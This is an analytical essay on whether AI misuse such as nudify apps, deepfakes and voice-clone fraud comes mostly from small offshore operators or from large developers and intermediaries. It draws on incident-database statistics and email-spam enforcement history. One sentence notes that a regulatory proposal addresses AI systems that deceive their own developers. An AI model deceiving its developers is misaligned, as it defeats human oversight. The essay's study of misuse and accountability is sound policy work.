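# How Much AI Misuse Comes from Small, Unaccountable Actors

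## Who counts as a small, unaccountable actor

Most people use generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio and video, for ordinary purposes. Some use them to defraud strangers, imitate a relative's voice on the phone or make sexual images of classmates. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to harm others, so it excludes accidents and malfunctions.

People who work on AI policy disagree about who is behind AI misuse. Some say most of it comes from small operators who hide their names or work from abroad, beyond the reach of regulators. Others say it passes through a few large, identifiable companies. No one has measured the overall split, and the two sides often mean different parties when they talk about who is responsible.

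An operator is whoever runs the app, website, bot or calling campaign through which the harm reaches its victims, and is often not the company that trained the model. Operators depend on intermediaries, meaning businesses such as app stores, advertising networks, payment processors, web hosts and phone carriers. A long tail is a large number of small actors who are each responsible for little but whose combined share may be large. The dispute is about how much AI misuse comes from such a tail.

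### The two answers

The case for the offshore view starts from a comparison with offshore finance. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, imagined a firm that wants to swing a neighbouring country's election with AI-written misinformation, which is illegal in its home country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from a firm in Ireland, buys data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Stopping the scheme would require half a dozen governments to cooperate. Nussbaum also argued that since shipowners can escape safety and labour rules by registering huge, easily tracked vessels in Panama and Liberia, software owners should be able to escape rules more easily, because software is far easier to move. He granted that in 2023 the most effective models belonged to large firms "with much to lose", but he expected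 smaller models to spread to less constrained organisations.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, made the technical part of the argument. He wrote that regulators' plans for AI assumed that powerful models need enormous data centres, which few firms could build and nobody could easily hide, and that the amount of computing power gave early warning of danger. He expected these assumptions to weaken as models shrank and as developers released more open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change without the developer's knowledge. On the trends he cited, training a model in 2029 to match the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in which each increase in scale brings less improvement, so the lead of the largest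 systems shrinks. Both works forecast who will be able to do harm, without counting who does it.

The offshore view also rests on the claim that rules bind the people who intend to follow them. Rupy (2026) helped develop the US phone industry's system for tracing illegal calls. In *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, he told a congressional subcommittee that the compliance mandates in telemarketing law "primarily burden legitimate callers" while scammers ignore them. He was opposing a telemarketing bill and said little about AI, but the reasoning carries over, since heavier duties on lawful firms do not restrain actors who ignore the law. However, he also credits enforcement with steep falls in several kinds of illegal call, which limits how far the argument applies.

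The opposing view focuses on the businesses that the harm passes through. Nudify apps use AI to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs, normally without consent. Sherman's *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) blames the two companies whose stores carry them. She cites an investigation that put Apple's and Google's combined revenue from such apps at $3.9 billion. Sherman is a campaigner, and the figure probably includes a good deal of revenue unrelated to abuse, because it counts Grok, the general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a nudify app.

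According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), companies that provide the underlying models "arguably have far greater leverage" over misuse than the businesses that deploy them, because the providers decide when to release a capability, who may use it and which security measures to build in. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI video, where the choices of developers and of the platforms that distribute models shape the misuse that follows. This leverage may also grow, since many applications could end up running on a small set of systems from a handful of companies, a possibility raised in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

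Both answers can be true, because the offshore view is about who does the harm and the opposing view is about who could most easily prevent it.

### The chain behind one set of images

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026 over sexual images of themselves as minors. SFist (2026) reported that, according to the plaintiffs, someone close to one of them ran yearbook and social media photographs of the three and at least 18 others through a phone app.

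The user chose the victims and made the requests, and police later made an arrest. The operator was whoever ran the app, which the plaintiffs did not name. In March the plaintiffs identified the model developer as xAI, which they said licensed Grok to outside app makers, some of them overseas, in a way that kept the company at a distance from liability. In July they amended the complaint to add that the app had relied on tools from Stability AI, the company that makes the Stable Diffusion image generator, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Both statements may be right, since an app can use more than one model, but an outsider cannot easily tell which models an app uses.

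Because Stability AI's models are open-weight, a modifier can come between the developer and the operator, retraining the downloaded parameters or removing their restrictions and passing the result on. An operator can also do this work. The intermediaries were the store or website that supplied the app, and Discord and Telegram, where people traded the images.

One can argue that the user, the operator or the model developer caused the images. The images would not exist without the user, but they might exist without the operator, since the user could have looked for another app. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, argues that Stability AI once released a version with stronger safeguards, found it less popular and removed the safeguards from the next release. Stability AI replies that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong". Even if it had kept the safeguards,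 an operator could still have turned to an older release or to another developer's model. Each party further up the chain from user to developer affects more images but knows less about any one of them, and the maker of an open-weight model generally cannot see what users ask it to produce. People therefore tend to assign blame near the bottom of the chain, where the intent is, but look to the top for prevention.

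Lawyers and officials have gone after every part of this chain. Police arrested the user, and the plaintiffs sued the developers. San Francisco's city attorney targeted the intermediaries, sending Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has sued an operator.

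Another plaintiff in the xAI suit says that her stepfather made images of her with Grok directly, which would make xAI both the developer and the operator. Lieff Cabraser brings the case for two nationwide classes, people whose childhood photographs were processed by Grok and people whose photographs were processed by apps built on Stability AI's models. A tally of misuse by operator would list the Grok images under a famous company and the others under little-known app makers, although in both cases one individual started with a photograph.

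### Small, anonymous, offshore, unwilling

The phrase "small, unaccountable actor" packs together four properties that need not coincide.

Whether a developer counts as small depends on the measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses sorting developers by headcount, training spending, their models' performance on tests of dangerous capabilities, and effect on society. A developer can be small by one measure and large by another, since three people can run an app with a million users. Small size also reveals nothing about intent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* gives the example of staged release, a precaution in which a developer widens access step by step, which may burden academics and small developers more than large companies. A small developer may skip it for lack of staff rather than out of bad intent.

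An actor who is anonymous to one observer may be known to another. A payment processor, for example, may hold the name of an operator whom a victim cannot trace. Sometimes a large company withholds identifying information. Lieff Cabraser alleges that xAI left the internet address out of its report on the stepfather and then ignored investigators' requests for it, which delayed the case for weeks. In other cases the name on file is false. The Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious US phone calls back through each carrier that passed them on, found phone companies listed in the official register under stolen identities, according to *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary of the group's work by the software vendor TransNexus.

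A company is offshore only in relation to some regulator. Nussbaum points out that American states serve as havens for one another, Delaware for incorporation and South Dakota for trusts. The phone figures also make it less clear how much of the problem is foreign. About half of the group's traces ended abroad in 2020, against fewer than 10 percent in 2025. Those figures rely on what phone companies declare about themselves, so some of the fall may come from foreign callers who have learned to register as American. According to Rupy, foreign providers have also moved to SIM boxes, devices that feed calls into a mobile network from inside the United States. SIM boxes disguise the calls, but they generally require some physical presence in the country, which gives prosecutors a chance to reach people they ordinarily could not.

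Actors of every size can be unwilling to comply. Rupy attributes much phone fraud to cartels and organised crime groups "operating at industrial scale", which are anonymous, often foreign and contemptuous of the rules, but not small. Established firms also fall short. The Idaho Attorney General has announced an investigation of major phone companies over suspected scam calls that crossed their networks, and says larger providers have a greater responsibility to turn away known and repeat offenders.

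### Three tests of reach

Reach is the property that matters to an enforcer. An actor is within reach only if a regulator or court can identify it, establish authority over it and make it change its conduct.

Investigators can fail to identify an actor even with good records. In a 2026 case before the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone networks, investigators traced three calls upstream by asking each carrier who had handed it the call. All three trails ended at a firm called GUGUcompany, which did not respond. Investigators learned that another carrier, RGTN, had brought the calls onto the US network from a foreign provider, but they did not learn who had placed them.

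Authorities can act against property as well as people. New York's district attorney seized 12 websites that carried sexual deepfakes of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Seizing a site closes that address, but whoever ran it may open another.

Changed conduct is the test that enforcers most often leave unexamined, since a fine makes news on the day they impose it. One provider passed this test in a case unrelated to AI. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to respond to a legally binding information request. The provider had ignored the regulator's letters, but its site then had age checks, which suggests that a large enough fine can sometimes make an unwilling provider comply.

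Five harder cases pull the tests apart.

A large named company that permits abuse is easy to identify and sue. Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualised images from Grok, and in October Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation. The result of the last test is in doubt. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has.

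A Hong Kong company that sells nudify apps is offshore from California but can be sued in Hong Kong. Meta's *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) announced such a suit against Joy Timeline HK Limited, the firm behind the CrushAI apps. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta alleges that the firm repeatedly got around Meta's rules and ran more than 87,000 forbidden ads. If so, Meta's own sanctions had not changed the firm's conduct, and a court order would be a stronger version of the third test.

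A domestic phone carrier that exists for a few months looks accountable on paper because it has a registration and an American address. But penalties tend to arrive after the company has gone. The Industry Traceback Group encounters 30 or more new providers in an average month.

A volunteer who republishes altered open-weight models may use a pseudonym and live anywhere. Even if a court finds and punishes the volunteer, that will not undo the harm, because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

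A teenager who uses an app is the smallest of the five actors and the easiest to hold accountable. In Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*, parents allege that boys at a Pennsylvania private school made hundreds of sexual images of at least 59 girls. The parents sued the school by name and the AI companies as unnamed defendants, so the businesses were anonymous even though the pupils were known. Discipline or prosecution may well stop these boys, but it does not stop pupils at other schools from doing the same.

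### Why the answer matters for AI law

Legislators have tended to place the heaviest duties on the largest developers, identified by thresholds such as computing power. Britain's Labour government promised binding rules for "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, covers systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build, which in the United States means five to ten firms. If the offshore view is right, such laws constrain the companies that least need it while scam callers and nudify sites carry on, but if the opposing view is right, a duty on a few firms changes what thousands of operators can do.

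Some evidence counts against the thresholds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed reports in the AI Incident Database and found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is; many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. However, the review covers accidents and failures of human oversight as well as misuse, so it cannot show who misuses AI. Supporters of rules for the largest developers are also concerned about other dangers. The Carnegie proposal addresses biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and systems that deceive their own developers. A law can be well designed for those risks and do nothing about nudify apps, so it would be a mistake to offer it as a remedy for both.

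Legislators can also regulate a use of AI regardless of the size of the company behind it, as the European Union did with its ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in December 2026. On paper, the ban applies to a one-person site as much as to xAI, but enforcers can find xAI more easily.

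## What it means to say that a share of misuse comes from them

People who say that small actors cause most AI misuse usually don't specify what total they mean. It could be the number of operators, recorded incidents, images or victims, the amount of money, or the harm weighted by severity. Small actors can account for nearly all of one total and very little of another.

### One set of facts, several shares

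In an invented example, people use one large AI service to make 1,000,000 abusive images of real people in a year. The images are all fairly mild, and an analyst rates each at severity 1. In the same year, 50 small websites make 2,000 explicit images each, or 100,000 in total, and the analyst rates each of these at severity 5.

Counting victims and money requires two more assumptions. Every image from the large service shows a different person, while customers of the small sites make 20 images of each victim. The large service is free, and the small sites charge a dollar an image.

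| What the analyst counts | Large service | 50 small sites | Small sites' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| Images | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
| Images multiplied by severity | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 33% |
| People shown | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Revenue from the images | $0 | $100,000 | 100% |

All five shares are correct. An official who opened one file for each operator would see almost only small sites, while a moderator who drew abusive images at random would find that about one in eleven came from a small site. Real revenue is harder to divide than the table suggests, because a service that earns most of its money from lawful use has no separate income from abuse. The $3.9 billion estimate for nudify apps has this problem because it counted Grok as one of them.

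The severity row is the least reliable because it depends on a multiplier that nobody has measured. If an image from a small site is *s* times as harmful as one from the large service, the small sites' share of the harm is *s* / (10 + *s*), which is 33 percent when *s* is 5, 50 percent when *s* is 10 and 67 percent when *s* is 20.

Rating scales do not measure how many times worse one incident is than another. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts reports of AI harm, scores incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical paper that uses the tracker's data, treats these scores as rankings, so a 5 is worse than a 4 but not by any fixed amount. The multiplication in the table assumes a fixed amount. It is safer to say that the small sites made all of the severity 5 images and none of the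 severity 1 images, and to let readers judge how much worse a 5 is.

Operators are also harder to count than they appear in the table. If 40 of the 50 sites have the same owner, only 11 small actors remain. They are still 92 percent of operators and make the same share of the images as before, but one of them now makes 80,000 images, four times as many as the other ten together. An enforcer who knew about the common owner would have an obvious first target. This problem arises in practice with nudify apps, since one company can sell several under different names.

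A share of the total also doesn't measure how often people abuse each service. Suppose the large service made 100 million images that year, 1 percent of them abusive, while the small sites made only abusive images. An image from a small site would then be a hundred times as likely to be abusive, even though the small sites produced a small part of the abuse. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw incident counts combine how readily people report harm, how widely they use a system and how much harm each use does.

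Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that requires the analyst to state these choices: among a stated group, exposed in a stated way, how many stated harms occur in a stated period? In that form, "most AI misuse comes from small actors" might become "Of the sexual images of real people that AI tools made without consent in 2026, how many came from sites with fewer than ten staff?" Someone could in principle answer that question, but the answer would not cover phone fraud or fake news videos.

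### How the AI Incident Database gathers its cases

Several published figures on who is behind AI harm come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies mainly on news reports. Its founder, McGregor (2026), recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on it in late 2018, when aviation and nuclear power kept systematic records of their failures but AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes.

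Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors review the reports and merge those about the same event into one numbered entry, with fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. The deployer is whoever is responsible for the system in real-world use, usually its operator. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues define an incident in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* as any alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system, so an entry records an allegation and does not establish who was at fault. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, reported 148 new entries between May and July 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup*, which took the numbering to 1618.

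The editors have to decide what counts as one event, which is especially hard with disinformation. Paeth and colleagues point out that the database counts a single deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, as one entry, and also counts Russia's whole use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine as one entry.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories automatically and includes hazards, meaning dangers that have not yet done harm. It lists about 18,935 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both sources with a third catalogue, the AIAAIC repository, then screened out hazards and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from the OECD. A "share of AI incidents" can therefore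 mean a share of very different totals.

### Who the entries name

MIT's tracker uses a language model to label each incident in the database's reports by type of harm, cause and severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents. It also lists OpenAI (14 percent) and Meta (10 percent) as the developers with the most incidents, but those percentages cover only incidents whose developer is one of the ten that appear most often. If they exclude incidents with unknown developers, OpenAI's share of all incidents is about 7 percent at most.

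An unknown developer is not necessarily small. When a fraudster clones a voice, the victim and the police may never learn which tool he used, and it could have come from a well-known company. MIT's figure therefore shows how little outsiders know about the tools behind AI harm, but it does not by itself support either side of the dispute.

Another analysis, Paligo's *The Anatomy of Harmful AI*, ranks deployers by their share of incidents. It is a marketing study by a Swedish maker of documentation software. Paligo's researchers sorted all 1,406 entries in the database as of March 2026, using keyword searches where the database had no labels. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, reported that unknown scammers and fraudsters ranked first at 15.1 percent of incidents, ahead of OpenAI at 4.6 percent, Google at 4.2 and Facebook at 3.8.

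This ranking groups all unidentified scammers together, at 15.1 percent or about 210 entries, but lists each company separately, and even separates Facebook from its owner Meta. The eight company names that PPC Land lists add up to 24.4 percent, or somewhat less if some entries name more than one of them. Unknown scammers therefore rank first only if the companies are counted separately.

The figures are also shares of all incidents, including accidents such as Tesla crashes and wrong answers from chatbots. In the version of MIT's data used in the Lorenz paper, 567 of 1,498 incidents, or 38 percent, fall under malicious actors. If the same proportion held in Paligo's set, and if every case involving an unknown scammer was misuse, those scammers would account for about 40 percent of the misuse entries. This is a rough estimate because it combines two classification systems, but it is a better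 measure of their share of misuse than 15 percent. The scammers are still unidentified, so the group could include criminal syndicates with hundreds of staff as well as people working alone.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied an earlier version of the database, which held 962 incidents in March 2025. They found that both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5 percent of incidents and neither in 9.4 percent. Four fifths of the incidents where neither was known involved deepfakes. Sixteen large technology companies, including OpenAI, Tesla and TikTok, appeared as developer or deployer in 35 percent of incidents.

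On these figures, the developer was missing in at most 28.5 percent of incidents, compared with MIT's "almost a half". The database may have taken in many more anonymous cases since, or the two teams may have used different rules for what counts as unknown.

Richards and colleagues also looked at who responded after an incident. Since 2023 the editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from a developer or deployer. Of the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, only five turned out to be official statements that the responsible party had volunteered. Most of the rest were comments given to journalists or regulators on request, or reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators.

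Companies that had both made and run the system accounted for 45 percent of all incidents but only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 29 percent of those with a response, three times their share of the database. One of these, which had 21 tagged responses, involved fake nude images of pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Parents organised, police investigated, the state promised a new law and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. People seem to have turned to legislators because there was nobody to hold responsible.

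The percentages are uncertain because there are only 48 of these incidents and the editors tagged them loosely. Even so, the findings suggest that an identifiable actor is not necessarily accountable. An actor named in an entry has passed only the first of the three tests of reach. Richards and colleagues found that large companies engaged seriously when a law applied and a regulator pressed them, and otherwise offered little. For example, after users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into racist posts, the company published a blog post promising to learn from it.

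The share also depends on which harms are counted. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC repository. Developer companies are the largest responsible group in that set, chiefly because they reused people's data without proper consent, while malicious individuals are the largest group for fake and non-consensual imagery. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read 499 incidents involving generative AI and found malicious use in 198 of them, about 40 percent. Counting only misuse is a reasonable way to study misuse, but it leaves out much of what large developers are accused of, so it cannot show that large companies do little harm.

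### Which way the records lean

Press coverage favours famous companies, and so do databases that draw on it. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton says that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta but do not mention the tool that made the scam. The database then lists Meta but not the toolmaker, which may be tiny. Booth found that major AI companies appear most often in the reports, although more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer.

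Other press habits have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues suspect that the press over-reports deepfake impersonations because they are sensational and easy to understand, which would inflate the count of lone fraudsters. Almost all the database's reports are in English, so it probably misses many operators who target speakers of other languages. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and nobody has a reliable way to correct for them.

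Companies could fill some of the gaps, since they can see abuse of their own services that no journalist will ever hear about, but they rarely do. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies and other organisations involved reported fewer than 2 percent of incidents themselves. McGregor attributes this to legal risk, because a written record of harm may become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society. Misuse that only the provider can see is therefore mostly absent from the database, which makes large companies look better than they should.

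A second distortion arises because entries vary widely in size. To test their method, Mengesha and colleagues counted conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, which is not misuse but illustrates the problem. For 2024 they found two matching entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the 12 concerned a single person each, so the other six accounted for nearly all of the conversations.

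Misuse entries vary in the same way. One may describe a single phone call with a cloned voice, and another may cover the thousands of sexualised images that Grok produced. In the invented example, the large service would probably get one entry. If journalists wrote separate stories about five of the small sites, those sites would account for five of the six entries, or 83 percent, while making less than 1 percent of the images. If one story covered all 50 small sites instead, their share of entries would be half.

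Language models assign many of the labels, which adds errors of another kind. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but that it has not yet completed a systematic validation study. Allmendinger and colleagues give more detail. They had two models label the same sample and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Over three runs, the models scored 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk but 0.66 to 0.84 on the deployer. These scores are respectable, but the deployer label, which matters most for counting operators, had the lowest score of any label. Both models also came from Anthropic, so they may share mistakes that a test of agreement between them would miss.

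Some disagreements are about who counts as a deployer. When hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, the AI Incident Database listed both the hackers and the company as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues use the definition in the EU's AI Act, which excludes people who use AI privately, and look for the organisation that provided or ran the system. A study that follows the database's practice will find many small deployers, while one that follows the Act will find fewer in the same news stories.

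### Putting bounds on the unattributed cases

Small actors' share of misuse can still be estimated when some of those responsible are unidentified, but less precisely. Suppose a database contains 1,000 misuse cases, and investigators know who was responsible for 500 of them. Small actors account for 150 of those, or 30 percent. Their share of all 1,000 cases would be 15 percent if large companies were responsible for the other 500, and 65 percent if small actors were. The true share is somewhere in that range, and these data are not enough to narrow it further.

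The same reasoning works for other numbers. If a fraction *u* of cases is unattributed, and small actors account for a fraction *s* of the rest, their true share lies between *s*(1 − *u*) and *s*(1 − *u*) + *u*, a range of width *u*. Finding out who was behind the unattributed cases narrows this range, but adding more cases does not if the same fraction of them is unattributed.

The 30 percent figure covers only the attributed cases. The true share for small operators is probably higher, because an operator who hides is harder to identify than an established company. To account for a majority of all cases, small operators would need to be behind more than 350 of the 500 unattributed ones, or over 70 percent. Anyone who believes that most misuse comes from small operators should therefore explain why a share that high is likely among the unsolved cases.

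The argument is weaker for developers, the group MIT's "almost a half" refers to. A missing developer name often means only that no reporter learned which tool a criminal had used. For operators, the better guide is the rough estimate that unidentified scammers make up 40 percent of misuse entries. With 40 percent unattributed and the same invented 30 percent among the rest, the range would run from 18 to 58 percent. That is somewhat narrower, but either side could still account for the majority.

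These bounds cover only the cases in the database. Atherton told Booth that all the world's reporting captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. If that fraction is one tenth and nothing is known about the rest, the range of 15 to 65 percent widens to 1.5 to 96.5 percent, which is almost uninformative. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to decline to give an estimate when the plausible range is too wide, and to treat that refusal as a finding.

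Better coverage is possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator, which draws on its main reporting system and at least ten others. With only 9 percent missing, a share calculated from the reports can be off by only a few points. AI misuse is harder to count because people who misuse AI try to avoid being reported, but the comparison gives some idea of what a usable count requires.

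Investigators could also narrow the range by tracing a random sample of the anonymous cases. Suppose they traced 100 of the 500 unattributed cases and found small actors behind 80. The estimate for the whole database would be 55 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way, instead of a range 50 points wide. Each sampled case they failed to trace would widen the range by half a point. The editors of a news archive can't do this kind of tracing, though phone companies can do it for suspicious calls.

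## Email spam: many senders, few suppliers

Around 2010, researchers traced email spam, a form of anonymous, cross-border abuse, from the infected computers that sent it to the banks that collected the money. They measured how easily spammers could replace parts of this chain that they lost, which nobody has yet done for AI misuse.

### How the business worked

Spam for pills, fake watches and pirated software was a form of advertising. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues described how specialists divided work that one spammer might have done alone a decade earlier. Some ran botnets, networks of infected computers under remote control, and rented them out to send mail. Affiliates used the mail to draw customers to an online shop for a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale. An affiliate programme designed the shop and arranged for suppliers to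 ship the goods. An acquiring bank, which accepts card payments for a shop, received the customer's money through Visa or Mastercard.

The researchers followed one message through the whole chain. On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra. It linked to a web address registered nine days earlier through a Russian registrar, a company that sells such addresses. A machine in Brazil hosted the shop, Pharmacy Express, which belonged to a Russian affiliate programme called Mailien. The payment page ran from Turkey, the money went to Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, and the goods arrived ten days later from Chennai in India.

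A spam business survives as long as it earns more from sales than it spends on sending mail. It therefore depends on the conversion rate, the probability that a message leads to a sale. *Spamalytics*, by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, treated this rate as the basis of the whole trade.

### McColo and the four-month recovery

In 2008, a single Californian company, McColo, hosted the servers that controlled several large botnets. Complaints about its customers had achieved little, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009). The Washington Post then showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both disconnected it on 11 November. The infected computers in six major botnets lost contact with their control servers and stopped sending spam.

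Google's *2008: The year in spam* (2009) put the fall at 70 percent, based on the mail Google filtered for businesses. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, saw a fall of about 60 percent, but noted that other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent. It suggested the low figures came from firms that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it.

The filtering firm Cloudmark disagreed, telling The Register (2008) that the shutdown had hurt minor spammers and left the largest unaffected. Clayton's data count against this. He examined seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam there had swung widely from day to day, which he attributed to a few major senders, and after the shutdown the volume was much lower and steadier. Cloudmark may have missed part of the fall because its filter at this provider ran only after other checks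 had discarded between a third and a half of the spam.

By late January 2009, Google measured a 156 percent rise in spam since November. If it measured from the low point, spam had climbed from 30 percent of its old volume to about 77 percent. Spam was back to its old volume by the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). Displacement, the part of a blocked activity that resumes through another route, was therefore complete in about four months. If the volume rose steadily between those dates, the shutdown still prevented about a third of the spam that would have been sent in those four months.

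Later shutdowns reduced spam for less time. In August 2009 Real Host, a Latvian provider linked to a botnet that sent 15 to 20 percent of the world's spam, went offline. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reported that spam fell 38 percent but recovered within days. Security teams then attacked botnets directly and crippled several, but spam in early 2010 was still 6 percent above its level a year earlier. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) concluded that spammers who lose a botnet "simply buy, rent, or deploy another". Google was selling spam filters at the time, but its own figures showed spam falling after each shutdown, so it had no obvious reason to hide a lasting success.

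### Three banks behind most of the spam

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the chain that spammers could not replace so easily. Between August and October 2010 they collected almost a billion links from spam, visited the sites with automated browsers, and kept those selling medicines, replica goods or software. They sorted these sites by page design and found that the 69,002 web addresses belonged to only 45 affiliate programmes. Three of these, RX-Promotion, Mailien and ZedCash, accounted for about two thirds of the spam for such goods.

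To find the banks, the researchers tried to buy something from each major programme. They attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and their card issuer told them which banks the sellers used. They found only 13 banks, three of which served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam.

The 95 percent figure weights the three banks by volume of spam, although it is often taken as their share of sales. As a measure of sales, it gives too much weight to any programme that advertised heavily and sold little. The researchers also assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which their purchases confirmed with two exceptions, and they left out pornography and gambling.

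Other parts of the chain were also highly concentrated, meaning that a few actors accounted for a large share of the total, but the cost of replacing those actors was different.

| Link in the chain | Largest supplier's share of spam | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | NauNet, almost 40% | Often under $1 for a new address |
| Web host | Evolva, over 10% | From about $30 a month, available on demand |
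| Acquiring bank | Azerigazbank, over 60% | At least five days, with part of the shop's revenue withheld as security |

Four months later the major programmes were still using almost the same set of banks. Only one new bank had appeared.

Spam senders look scattered when counted by computer but concentrated when counted by botnet. The Mega-D botnet alone had infected more than 250,000 computers, most of whose owners presumably didn't know. Yet according to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*, a handful of botnets sent as much as 90 percent of all spam. Despite this concentration, the effects of the McColo shutdown did not last, because botnet operators could rebuild. A point of control, where one actor's decision affects many operators, requires a supplier that many operators share and cannot easily replace. Based on evidence from 2010, only the banks met both conditions.

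### What happened when the card networks acted

Visa and several brand owners soon tested the idea. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk merchants, required banks that took them on to hold $100 million in capital, and raised its fines. Brand owners also gained a faster way to complain. They bought a counterfeit of their own product and passed the details to the card network, which identified the shop's bank and told it to act or pay a fine.

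For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) placed test orders over two years with 25 affiliate programmes selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. Of 676 attempts, 429 succeeded, with payments going through 30 banks. The researchers also obtained records of about 170 complaints, which let them compare merchant accounts that had drawn a complaint with those that had not. Whenever an account fell out of use, they checked where the programme's next order went.

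| Next order went through | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| A different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No bank: no order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints mostly led programmes to switch banks. Switching was expensive because banks commonly held back a tenth of a high-risk shop's revenue for three to six months, and a shop that left on bad terms could lose more than $1 million. Complaints did not make pharmacies more likely to stop taking orders. Software sellers did stop more often after complaints, though that comparison rests on only 16 accounts.

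Forum posts and the programmes' own announcements show the software trade's collapse more clearly. One large manufacturer had complained about every programme it could find and then about each new account they opened. In November 2011 one programme, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all such programmes had closed. The complaints were probably not the only cause, because a Latvian bank that several programmes used failed at about the same time in an unrelated banking crisis. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner had standing to complain about sales of that brand.

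Pharmacies had more money and more ways to adapt. Some telephoned new customers or demanded photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, which also lost them real customers. An affiliate of one such programme said only about 10 percent of his orders were going through. Some swapped Viagra for its generic equivalent to avoid trademark complaints. Many disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. In 2010 about a tenth of pharmacy payments carried the wrong category code, and by mid-2012 nearly 70 percent did.

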